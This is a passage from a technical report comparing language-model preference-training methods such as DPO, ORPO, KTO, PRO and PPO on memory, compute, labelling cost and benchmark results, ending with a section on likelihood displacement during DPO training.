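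*Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) measured peak memory when training Llama 3 8B on eight H100 GPUs. DPO used 77 GB per GPU, and SimPO, which has no reference model, used 69 GB. This 10% saving is close to the estimated 11%, but partly by coincidence. If the DPO run split its 144 GB evenly across the GPUs, each held only 18 GB of it, and activations and temporary storage took up most of the remaining 59 GB. Dropping the reference model probably saved some of that memory too.

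PPO also needs a generation cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't recompute them at each step. For a model shaped like Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token. Generating 512 responses of 1,000 tokens at once would fill about 67 GB, so a machine with less free memory has to generate them in groups.

### Ways to save memory

LoRA saves the most memory. At rank 16 on all the linear layers of Llama 3 8B, it trains about 42 million parameters, or 0.5% of the model. The frozen weights take 16 GB and the trained ones less than 1 GB, about 17 GB in total. DPO and KTO need no more than ORPO, because switching off the added weights turns the policy back into the reference model. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* therefore allows LoRA runs without a separate reference copy. PPO needs about 49 GB if the policy, critic and reward model each have their own frozen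 weights. Storing the frozen weights at 4 bits instead of 16 would cut each 16 GB copy to 4 GB.

Without LoRA, a team can compute the reference model's log-probabilities before training and then unload it, which reduces the memory needed for DPO and KTO to 128 GB. Hugging Face supports this for KTO, but not with streamed datasets or a reference model that changes during training. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also describes loading the reference model at 8 bits, which saves half as much memory as unloading it. TRL's trainers load a model given by name at 32 bits by default, and a frozen copy at that precision takes 32 GB, so the precision setting is worth checking.

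Ethayarajh and colleagues tried KTO without a reference model by assuming that the reference would give every response the same probability. This version scored 47.5 on GSM8K, between DPO and standard KTO, and was more sensitive to the weight on desirable responses. They also point out that a batch of single responses takes less memory than a batch of the same number of pairs. KTO loses part of that advantage because it needs several examples in each microbatch.

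In PPO, shrinking the reward model saves much less memory than shrinking the critic. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter reward model with one of 1 billion saves 14 GB, while the same change to the critic saves 112 GB. Making both changes cuts the total from 288 GB to 162 GB. InstructGPT's critic started from the weights of its six-billion-parameter reward model, so by the same arithmetic its largest run needed about 3,260 GB, compared with 6,300 GB for four models of equal size.

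PPO doesn't use all its models at once. In the set-up described in NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, the policy, critic and generation software share GPUs, and each moves to ordinary computer memory when it is not in use. The GPUs then need room only for the largest stage, which could be as little as 128 GB plus activations. However, moving weights back and forth takes time.

Other techniques reduce the memory that activations use. Gradient checkpointing, which Hugging Face turns on by default, discards most activations and recomputes them during the backward pass. Processing the vocabulary scores in chunks cut peak memory by 30% to 50% in Hugging Face's tests, but Hugging Face offers this only for SFT. For DPO and KTO, it supports Liger Kernel, a set of faster GPU routines, and says these reduce memory use by 60%.

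### Operations per response

A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about 4, so a full training pass takes about 6. One unit here means one operation per parameter per token of the prompt and response. The count excludes the extra computation that attention requires in very long texts.

ORPO and PRO need only the training pass, so each response takes 6 units of computation. DPO adds a forward pass through the reference model, for a total of 8. KTO takes 12, because estimating its reference point $z_0$ requires another forward pass through both models. Fixing $z_0$ at zero reduces KTO's total to 8.

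PPO's total depends on how many times it trains on each batch:

| Step | Units |
|---|---|
| The policy writes the response | 2 |
| The reward model scores it | 2 |
| The critic predicts the reward at each token | 2 |
| The policy recomputes its log-probabilities | 2 |
| The reference model computes its log-probabilities | 2 |
| Training the policy | 6 per epoch |
| Training the critic | 6 per epoch |

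The policy recomputes its log-probabilities because generation software can give slightly different numbers from the training code. With one epoch per batch, as in InstructGPT, the total is 22 units. With four epochs, as in NVIDIA's example and Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, it is 58. A critic and reward model of 1 billion parameters would reduce the one-epoch total to about 13. GRPO with a reward model takes 14 units.

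Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO needs two forward passes per pair, half as many as DPO. That reduces total computation by only about a quarter, from 16 units per pair to 12. If a team computes the reference log-probabilities once and trains for three epochs, the saving falls to 10%, with DPO taking 40 units per pair and ORPO 36. Skipping the SFT stage saves more, if the team is content with one-stage ORPO. One epoch of SFT on the chosen responses adds 6 units per pair, so the full DPO pipeline takes 22 units, compared with 12 for ORPO.

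PRO's advantage grows with the length of the list, because PRO processes each response only once. Nine responses take 54 units of computation. Splitting them into 36 separate pairs for DPO would take 576. Processing each response once and forming the pairs from the stored results reduces DPO's total to 72.

LoRA saves much less computation than memory. The backward pass still goes through the frozen layers, so a training pass takes about 4 units of computation instead of 6. Gradient checkpointing adds about 2 units to each training pass.

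An H100 can perform nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 1,000 seconds per unit to process 100,000 responses of 500 tokens each, including the prompt. ORPO would need 1.7 GPU-hours, DPO 2.2 and KTO 3.3.

### Why generating text is slow

Generation accounts for only 2 of PPO's units but often takes more time than everything else. During training, a GPU reads the model's weights from memory and applies them to all the tokens of a response together, but during generation it has to read the weights again for every new token, because each token depends on the one before. An H100 takes about 5 milliseconds to read 16 GB of weights and about 0.04 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the repeated loading of weights and cached results as the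 main limit on generation speed.

Generating many responses at once lets them share each read of the model's weights from memory, but the benefit shrinks as responses finish. *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed this for Llama 3.1 8B. Half the responses finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123. For three-quarters of the time, the GPUs were working on less than 1% of the responses. Training usually can't begin until the last response is finished.

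Generation's share of the time grows with response length:

| Source | Set-up | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | At least 50% |
| *EfficientRollout* | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% to 71% |
| *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) | Two reasoning set-ups | 65% to 72% |
| *History Rhymes* (2025) | Responses of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% to 91% |
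| *History Rhymes* | Responses of up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

These figures come from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, mostly without a critic. In such a run, the steps other than generation take roughly 8 to 10 units. If generation takes two-thirds of the time, it takes the same time as 16 to 20 units of training, not 2. Counting it as 18 raises PPO's total from 22 to 38 units of time with one epoch, and from 58 to 74 with four. Short chat responses should need a smaller correction.

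Speculative decoding recovers some of this time by having a small, fast model propose several tokens, which the policy then checks in one pass. In the table's two reasoning set-ups, it made generation 1.5 and 1.8 times as fast without a visible effect on accuracy, which would shorten the whole step by roughly 23% to 31%.

### How the estimates compare with measured runs

Published studies give training times to compare with the estimated ratios between methods. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) used LoRA on one H100, and three epochs took about 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 for DPO. *Introducing Spotlight* (2025), a paper on extracting key information from documents, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on an A100 with LoRA and 4-bit weights. One of them, Llama 3 8B, took 22 hours with SFT, 44 with DPO and 91 with KTO.

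*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared many methods in OXRL, a framework that holds the model, data and code fixed. The appendix gives no separate time for ORPO, but SimPO needs the same passes through the model and can stand in for it. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT and SimPO took 14 minutes each, DPO took 20 and KTO took 23. At 7 billion, with LoRA, SFT and SimPO took about 330 minutes each, DPO about 360 and KTO about 460.

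| Ratio of training times | Estimate | *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* | *Introducing Spotlight* | Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO to SFT | 2.5 to 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 to 2.1 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| DPO to SimPO | 1.3 to 1.5 | – | – | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| KTO to DPO | 1.4 to 1.7 | – | 2.1 to 2.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 |

The estimated order is correct, but individual ratios are off by up to a factor of about two and a half. Li's ratios are probably close to 1 because fixed overheads took most of the time. The 7-billion-parameter DPO run took six hours, but it should have taken under half an hour even if each of the study's 1,200 batches held eight pairs of the maximum length. Oddly, Li's 3-billion-parameter runs were also faster than the 1.5-billion ones, and a second table in the appendix lists the longest 7-billion run as 362 minutes, which conflicts with the 460 minutes for KTO.

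Small runs elsewhere are inefficient too. Hugging Face's example KTO run trains a half-billion-parameter model on about 14,000 examples in 30 minutes on eight H100s. That is 4 GPU-hours for a job that should take about 11 minutes on one GPU, based on the operation count. A team that has not timed its own set-up should allow for runs about ten times as long as the ideal figures.

Li's study also provides a check on the estimated compute for generating fresh responses. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO used 2.8 GPU-hours and DPO used 0.33, a ratio of 8.5. This version of GRPO generated four responses per prompt and had no critic, reward model or KL penalty. If both methods used the same number of prompts, the estimated ratio is 6.5 after correcting for slow generation. At half a billion parameters, the measured ratio was about 90, which the number of operations does not explain.

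A fair comparison is harder to find for PPO. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) lists 150 minutes for DPO with LoRA and 106 for PPO on the same task, but DPO ran on an A40 and PPO on the much faster A100.

At the price Li assumes, about $3 per GPU-hour, the 7-billion-parameter runs cost about $17 for SimPO, $18 for DPO and $23 for KTO. The whole study, with about 240 runs, cost roughly $705. Of the study's 235 GPU-hours, nine GRPO-type runs on the smallest model took 54 and evaluation took about 60.

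### One labelling budget

At $0.67 per comparison, a team with $10,000 for human labels can buy about 14,900 comparisons. Binary labels and rankings have no equally reliable price, but reading time gives a rough estimate. If the prompt and each response are equally long, an annotator reads three texts for a comparison, two for a binary label and four for a ranking of three responses.

| Format | Estimated price | Labels for $10,000 | Responses judged |
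|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | $0.45 | 22,400 | 22,400 |
| Pair | $0.67 | 14,900 | 29,900 |
| Ranking of three | $0.89 | 11,200 | 33,600 |

Rankings cover the most responses for the money, but annotators need time to sort the responses as well as read them. At the $1.30 per task paid in the explanation study, the budget pays for only 7,700 rankings. Binary labels are the least efficient format for paid annotators, but a team that gets them free from users can spend the money on checking a sample of them.

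Three epochs on any of these datasets processes roughly 70,000 to 100,000 responses. With the tenfold allowance, a run of 100,000 responses on an H100 at $3 an hour costs about $50 with ORPO or PRO, $67 with DPO and $100 with KTO. After the correction for slow generation, PPO costs $317 with one epoch per batch and $617 with four. Training its reward model adds little, because one epoch on 14,900 pairs takes less than 2 units per response when spread over the 100,000 responses.

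Tuning multiplies these costs. Trying three values each for two settings, such as the learning rate and $\beta$, takes nine runs. KTO with unbalanced labels may also need tuning of the weight on the rarer label, which would bring the total to 27 runs and $2,700. PPO has at least three settings that matter: the policy's learning rate, the critic's learning rate and the KL coefficient. Trying all 27 combinations costs $8,550 with one epoch, nearly as much as the labels. Varying one setting at a time takes seven runs and about $2,200, but it can miss combinations that work well together.

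When an AI judge supplies the labels, computation can cost more than labelling. At half a cent per comparison, $10,000 buys two million pairs. One epoch of DPO on all of them would cost about $2,700, and nine tuning runs about $24,000, so it makes sense to tune on a small sample. With human labels, the total costs of the three losses and DPO differ by only a few hundred dollars, too little to decide between them.

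The totals below assume full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model, $10,000 of human labels, nine tuning runs for DPO, ORPO, KTO and Preference Ranking Optimisation, and 27 for PPO. The final model is the one from the best tuning run. The PPO figures are the least certain.

| Method | Memory, full | Memory, LoRA | Units per response | Labels bought | One run | All tuning runs | Labels and tuning |
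|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 144 GB | 17 GB | 8 | 14,900 pairs | $67 | $600 | $10,600 |
| ORPO | 128 GB | 17 GB | 6 | 14,900 pairs | $50 | $450 | $10,450 |
| KTO | 144 GB | 17 GB | 12, or 8 with $z_0=0$ | 22,400 binary labels | $100 | $900 | $10,900 |
| PRO | 128 GB | 17 GB | 6 | 11,200 rankings of three | $50 | $450 | $10,450 |
| PPO, one epoch | 288 GB | 49 GB | 22 | 14,900 pairs for the reward model | $317 | $8,550 | $18,550 |
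| PPO, four epochs | 288 GB | 49 GB | 58 | 14,900 pairs for the reward model | $617 | $16,650 | $26,650 |

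## What controlled comparisons show

The papers that introduced ORPO, KTO and PRO all reported that their method beat DPO. When other teams ran the comparison, DPO usually did as well or better. PPO has a better record against DPO, but those results don't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of training on fresh responses.

### Why each method wins in its own paper

Song and colleagues reported that PRO beat DPO by 2.6 points on the original HH-RLHF pairs. In 2024 Xu and colleagues tested both methods on the same dataset and found that PRO did no better than SFT, while DPO did much better than either. The two teams started from different generations of Llama and scored the results with different reward models, so both findings could be correct.

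The starting model alone can determine whether a method helps. In its original form, ORPO scored more than twice as high as SFT when both started from a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, but it did not improve a Llama 3 model that had already been post-trained.

Weak baselines are another common cause. Researchers spend months finding good settings for their own method but often run DPO at its default $\beta$ of 0.1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for the best value on UltraFeedback, they found 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B. A method that beats DPO at 0.1 may therefore not beat DPO with a tuned $\beta$.

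Results also depend on how answers are judged. Many tests ask GPT-4 which of two answers is better, and such judges tend to favour longer answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 therefore gives both a raw win rate and an estimate of what it would be if the answers were equally long. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' first experiment, DPO led two-stage ORPO on the raw figure (20.0% to 17.8%), while ORPO led on the adjusted one (24.1% to 23.4%). Both gaps are within the margin of error, but researchers could present either method as the winner by choosing which figure to report.

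### PPO against DPO and PRO

Xu and colleagues wanted to know why DPO topped academic benchmarks while products such as ChatGPT relied on PPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with several methods and scored the replies with the separate reward model they had used when testing PPO's settings. They also used GPT-4 to compare each model's replies with the SFT model's.

| Method | Reward score | Wins against SFT | Losses against SFT |
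|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – |
| PRO | 0.529 | 34% | 33% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53% | 16% |
| Repeated DPO | 0.678 | 54% | 13% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58% | 13% |

In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies to DPO's 42% of the time, preferred DPO's 30% of the time, and called the rest ties. It also preferred PPO to repeated DPO, by 36% to 28%. PRO's poor result may not extend to long rankings, because HH-RLHF has only two replies per prompt.

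For repeated DPO, the team sampled new responses from the current model, labelled them with a reward model and ran DPO again with the latest policy as the new reference model. This closed nearly two-thirds of the reward gap between DPO and PPO.

The effect was larger on SafeRLHF, a set of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness scores in the table are relative to a model that the dataset's creators released.

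| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also dropping pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also dropping pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Repeated DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Repeated DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
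| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Starting from a model that had seen similar text was alone enough to raise DPO's safety by 16 points, whereas PPO reached 99.5% without that step. Repeated DPO matched PPO on safety but remained less helpful. The study's main results list only the safest single-round DPO model. The version that kept pairs of safe responses was more helpful than the PPO model in the table, but one in five of its responses was unsafe.

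PPO's advantage was clearest in programming, where tests replaced the reward model. For repeated DPO on APPS, the team sampled five programs per problem and used the tests to label them. If none passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. The table shows the share of introductory problems that each model solved within five attempts.

| Code Llama | SFT | Repeated DPO | PPO |
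|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

At 7 billion parameters, neither method improved on SFT. On CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, the 34-billion-parameter model could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, SFT 15.2%, repeated DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none.

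The DPO model had collapsed after one epoch and wrote "many meaningless code snippets", so its score of zero is little evidence of how a successful DPO run would compare. Xu and colleagues had also worked out which settings PPO needed for these coding tasks. Their results show that PPO could do much better than its reputation in 2024 suggested, but they are weaker evidence for the size of its lead.

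The study also gives a theoretical reason for DPO's trouble, based on the example in which DPO can give 90% of its probability to a response that nobody judged. Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to a set of comparisons also minimises the DPO loss on those comparisons. The proof relies on the same cancellation as DPO's derivation. The reverse does not hold, because the policy in the example minimises the DPO loss but PPO cannot reach it.

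The theorem assumes perfect optimisation, which no real run achieves. But DPO did show the predicted fault in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where the probability of one response not in the data rose from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar errors, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting them.

### Twenty losses on one mathematics dataset

Xu and colleagues compared pipelines that differed in many ways. In the OXRL study of March 2026, Li kept more of the setup constant. Every run started from a Qwen 2.5 instruction-tuned model and used the same optimiser and learning rate, and all the training problems came from GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. SFT trained on the dataset's solutions, while the preference methods trained on pairs that the models had generated.

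In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other preference losses, five times each. ORPO came first with 53.9% of test problems correct, KTO scored 50.5%, DPO 49.8% and SimPO 38.2%. With 19 comparisons against DPO, a few could look significant by chance, so Li required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05. ORPO's lead over DPO had a p-value of 0.013, which did not meet this threshold. Only SimPO's score was significantly different from DPO's, and it was lower.

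Li states that five runs per method could detect a difference of one point. But DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so a typical method would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the test. The experiment therefore rules out large improvements over DPO, but ORPO's lead of four points could be real. Li also doesn't explain why the reported accuracies vary between runs for all 20 methods, when the appendix says a bug in shuffling the data made 12 of them end every run with exactly the same loss.

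SimPO probably came last because of its settings. Li used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of at least 2. The margin divided by $\beta$ is the target gap in average log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. This gap is between 0.2 and 0.75 at the recommended settings. At Li's it is 5, which would make the chosen response's tokens about 150 times as likely, on average, as the rejected one's.

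A second experiment compared fewer methods at four model sizes. It included IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two log-ratios. The GRPO row gives results for SGRPO, Li's best version.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
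| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – | – |

SimPO was the worst of the offline methods at sizes up to 3 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, while SFT fell from best to worst. Li concludes that small experiments do not predict which method will perform best at 7 billion parameters and recommends SimPO at that size.

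The last column counts an answer if the number appears anywhere in the text, while the other columns count it only if the model wrote it in the required format. By the looser measure, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters and SimPO is fourth of five, which suggests a different choice of method. SimPO's rise came mostly from formatting, but SFT's fall from first to last among the offline methods appears in both measures.

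The 3-billion-parameter results are a questionable basis for any trend. Ignoring format, that model solved 62.9% of the problems before training, but it solved only 41% to 44% after training with SFT, DPO or SimPO. The reversal between 3 and 7 billion parameters therefore partly reflects a comparison between runs that made the smaller model worse and runs that improved the larger one.

The 7-billion-parameter runs also used LoRA, whereas the main runs at smaller sizes trained all the weights. Li ran both versions at 3 billion parameters and found differences of at most 1.6 points. LoRA is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, but Li did not train all the weights at 7 billion.

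The choice of method hardly mattered outside GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods differed by up to 19 points on GSM8K but by no more than 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models differed by less than half a point on average, and all scored close to the starting model. The training data all came from one set of school problems, so there was little reason to expect a change elsewhere. A team that trains on varied conversations could still see differences between methods across many tasks.

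### Comparing responses or scoring them singly

The eight losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested differ in how they score a response, for example with DPO's log-ratio or ORPO's log odds. They also differ in whether they depend on the gap between two scores (pairwise losses) or on each score separately (pointwise losses).

The team gave every method an SFT model to start from and a $\beta$ to tune. For most methods they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and three or four learning rates. The whole study, which appeared at ICML 2026, used about 651 GPU-days. In the table, the Reddit column gives win rates for summaries by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length. The mathematics columns give averages over six tests with Qwen 2.5.

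| Method | Loss | Reddit, 3B | AlpacaEval 2.0, 3B | AlpacaEval 2.0, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
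| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. The same was true with Mistral 7B on both tests, and at 14 billion parameters on mathematics, where the average gap was 1.5 points. The two groups were much closer with the 3-billion-parameter models.

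ORPO ranks first on AlpacaEval at 8 billion parameters only with exactly the right settings. ORPO averages 25.7% across its three best configurations, while DPO averages 26.2% across its own three best. No tuned pairwise loss is reliably better than the others.

The cleanest evidence comes from pairs of losses that use the same score. ORPO and ASFT both use log odds, and at 8 billion parameters ORPO reached 28.3% on AlpacaEval, against 20.8% for ASFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues also took two scores from other papers and put each into a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On the mathematics tests at 14 billion parameters, the pairwise version reached 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2% with the first score, and 28.4% and 27.5% with the second. At 7 billion parameters, the differences were only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

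Responses A and B from the worked example show how the two kinds of loss differ. DPO's loss for the pair was 0.644 whether the log-ratios were 1 and 0 or −4 and −5, because the gap is the same. A simple pointwise loss on the same log-ratios is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\beta h(y_l)\big)$$

At $\beta=0.1$ this gives 1.338 in the first case and 1.387 in the second. It therefore pushes the policy to correct a fall that both responses share, whereas a shared fall does not change the DPO loss.

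That push can also be wasted. Suppose both responses to a prompt are much more likely than under the reference model, with scaled log-ratios of 2 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one. DPO pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with a weight of 0.27 each. The pointwise loss pushes them in the same directions, but with weights of 0.12 for the chosen score and 0.73 for the rejected one. Most of this update lowers the prompt's average score, although the responses are already in the right order.

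Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this correction uses some of a model's limited capacity. On easy tasks a model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones it can do neither job well, so the gap appears only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation with tiny networks. When some prompts had higher scores than others, pointwise losses did worse at intermediate network sizes, and the gap closed with more than four hidden units. All the losses did equally well when no prompt had an advantage. The explanation fits the results, but it would be more convincing if the team could predict which tasks are intermediate for a given model.

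The study does not include KTO by name, but it comes very close. For one chosen and one rejected response, with equal weights and the reference point $z_0$ fixed at zero, KTO's loss is

$$\big[1-\sigma(\beta h(y_w))\big]+\big[1-\sigma(-\beta h(y_l))\big]=1-\sigma\big(\beta h(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta h(y_l)\big)$$

This loss is APO-Zero's plus 1, a constant that has no effect on training. APO-Zero trailed tuned DPO by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval at 8 billion parameters and by 2.0 points on mathematics at 14 billion. Including KTO's usual reference point might narrow the gap, but removing it made little difference to AlpacaEval scores in Ethayarajh and colleagues' own test. A team with paired data therefore has little reason to split the pairs for KTO.

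These results come from offline training on UltraFeedback for chat and on one collection of mathematics pairs. GPT models judged the main chat tests. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose each method's best settings by its benchmark score, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

### Better data against a better algorithm

Li names only a few earlier comparisons of this kind. In one, Ivison and colleagues (2024) started from a single SFT model and varied the preference data, algorithm, reward model and training prompts in turn. Better preference data made the largest difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Replacing DPO with PPO improved scores by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks.

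Ivison and colleagues compared 14 preference datasets. The best were synthetic and varied, with separate ratings for different aspects of each response. Accurate preference labels mattered more than the quality of the responses themselves. This finding suits DPO better than ORPO's original loss or PRO, which also train the model to imitate the top response.

Tuning each method fairly takes many runs. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in about 3,500 runs, or roughly 200 per algorithm, across different tasks, rewards and settings. It used a single model size, so it cannot show whether the ranking changes with scale. Li covered four sizes but with far fewer runs and very little tuning. Both rankings come from other people's models and data, and a few dozen runs on a team's own would at least show which method works best there.

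### Fresh responses or a fixed dataset

The choice of loss is separate from the choice of data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists PPO and GRPO as online methods and KTO and ORPO as offline ones, but developers can also use DPO and KTO with newly generated responses.

The losses can be closely related. If GRPO samples two responses to a problem, one right and one wrong, the rewards are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The advantages are then +1 and −1, so the update raises the probability of the right response and lowers that of the wrong one, as DPO does with a pair. Li notes that other researchers have shown GRPO and DPO to be theoretically equivalent, and regards the OXRL results as partly contradicting this finding because GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters. But methods with similar losses can give different results when only one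 of them trains on fresh responses.

Three sets of experiments help show how much models gain from training on fresh responses. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on HH-RLHF, repeating DPO on new samples raised the reward score from 0.611 to 0.678, and switching from repeated DPO to PPO added another 0.040. Fresh responses helped DPO, KTO and GRPO alike in the *Humanline* experiments, so the gain isn't specific to reinforcement learning. In Li's study, GRPO beat every offline method at 1.5 billion parameters but fell slightly behind DPO at 0.5 billion. Li attributes the difference to the larger model solving enough problems to learn from its own correct solutions.

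All of these comparisons change something besides the freshness of the responses. Fresh responses need labels, so the online runs also had a reward model or an answer checker that could score text outside the original dataset. Repeated DPO also changed the reference model after every round. That may matter a good deal, since updating the reference model accounted for most of the improvement in the *Humanline* runs on a fixed dataset.

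Fresh responses also don't guarantee a good result. Repeated DPO didn't improve on SFT in any of Xu and colleagues' coding tests, even though running the programs gave nearly perfect labels. On the hardest problems, however, the chosen program often came from the dataset, so only the rejected one was fresh. In Li's study, GRPO scored 58.0% at 1.5 billion parameters, while two related online methods scored 39.6% and 5.2%. The spread among these three methods is wider than the spread among all 20 offline losses.

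Theory does not favour either approach overall. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares them when the reward model can't fully represent people's preferences or the policy can't represent the best behaviour. If only the policy is limited, learning a reward first has the advantage. If only the reward model is limited, DPO can do better. In some cases where both models are limited, DPO on fresh responses outperforms both methods. The paper also constructs a case in which only a few features determine the reward, and a separate reward model learns them from far fewer comparisons than DPO needs.

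A reward model is often easier to get right than a policy because judging an answer is easier than writing one. That may be why PPO and GRPO do well when a program checks the result, but less clearly in ordinary dialogue. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that carefully tuned PPO with on-policy sampling can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks.

A team can train on fresh responses without using PPO. *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, which tests sixteen algorithms, cites PPO's complexity and inefficiency as the reason researchers turned to simpler methods such as REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) recommends GRPO, especially when rewards for responses to the same prompt are easy to compare, as when a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Repeated DPO requires less change if a team already has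 a DPO pipeline and a trustworthy reward model. Without a reliable way to label new responses, an offline loss on good human preference pairs is safer.

### What open models have used

DPO caught on among open models because it worked at a time when few other methods did. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most open models that people called aligned had only been through SFT. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Tülu 2 and 3, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that later used DPO or a variant.

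Meta's team tried PPO for Llama 3 but chose DPO because it needed less computation for large models and performed better, particularly at following instructions. They ran DPO in several rounds, each time collecting new preferences on responses from their latest models, so the training was not purely offline.

Later developers often combined the two approaches. For Qwen2.5, released in 2024, Alibaba's team first used DPO on tasks such as mathematics and coding, which have right answers but are hard for a reward model to judge. They then used GRPO with a reward model for qualities such as helpfulness and concision. DeepSeek used GRPO for both human preferences and reasoning. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, released in November 2025, with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

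None of these models used ORPO, KTO or PRO as its main method. Their developers had large budgets and could generate or buy preference pairs, so they had little need for a method that saves memory or learns from single ratings, though a small team may need one.

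## How training goes wrong and how to notice

A preference loss can fall steadily while the model gets worse, because the loss measures how well the policy separates labelled responses, not how good its own answers are. PPO's average reward has a similar weakness, since it is only as reliable as the reward model. To catch problems early, a team has to track a few other quantities, most of which take little compute.

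### Chosen answers become less likely

During DPO training, chosen responses often lose probability along with the rejected ones, a problem known as likelihood displacement. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so other responses must gain what the chosen and rejected ones lose, and the DPO loss does not depend on which responses gain it.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a prompt with three possible responses, one of which is not in the data. The first row of the table gives the responses' starting probabilities. The other rows show invented results of training, with losses at $\beta=0.1$.

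| | Chosen | Rejected | Not in the data | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| The pair keeps its total share | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.645 |
| Both responses lose | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.645 |

Both trained policies make the chosen response twice as likely as the rejected one, so their losses are equal. But the policy in the last row usually writes a response that nobody judged, much as in Xu and colleagues' three-response example.

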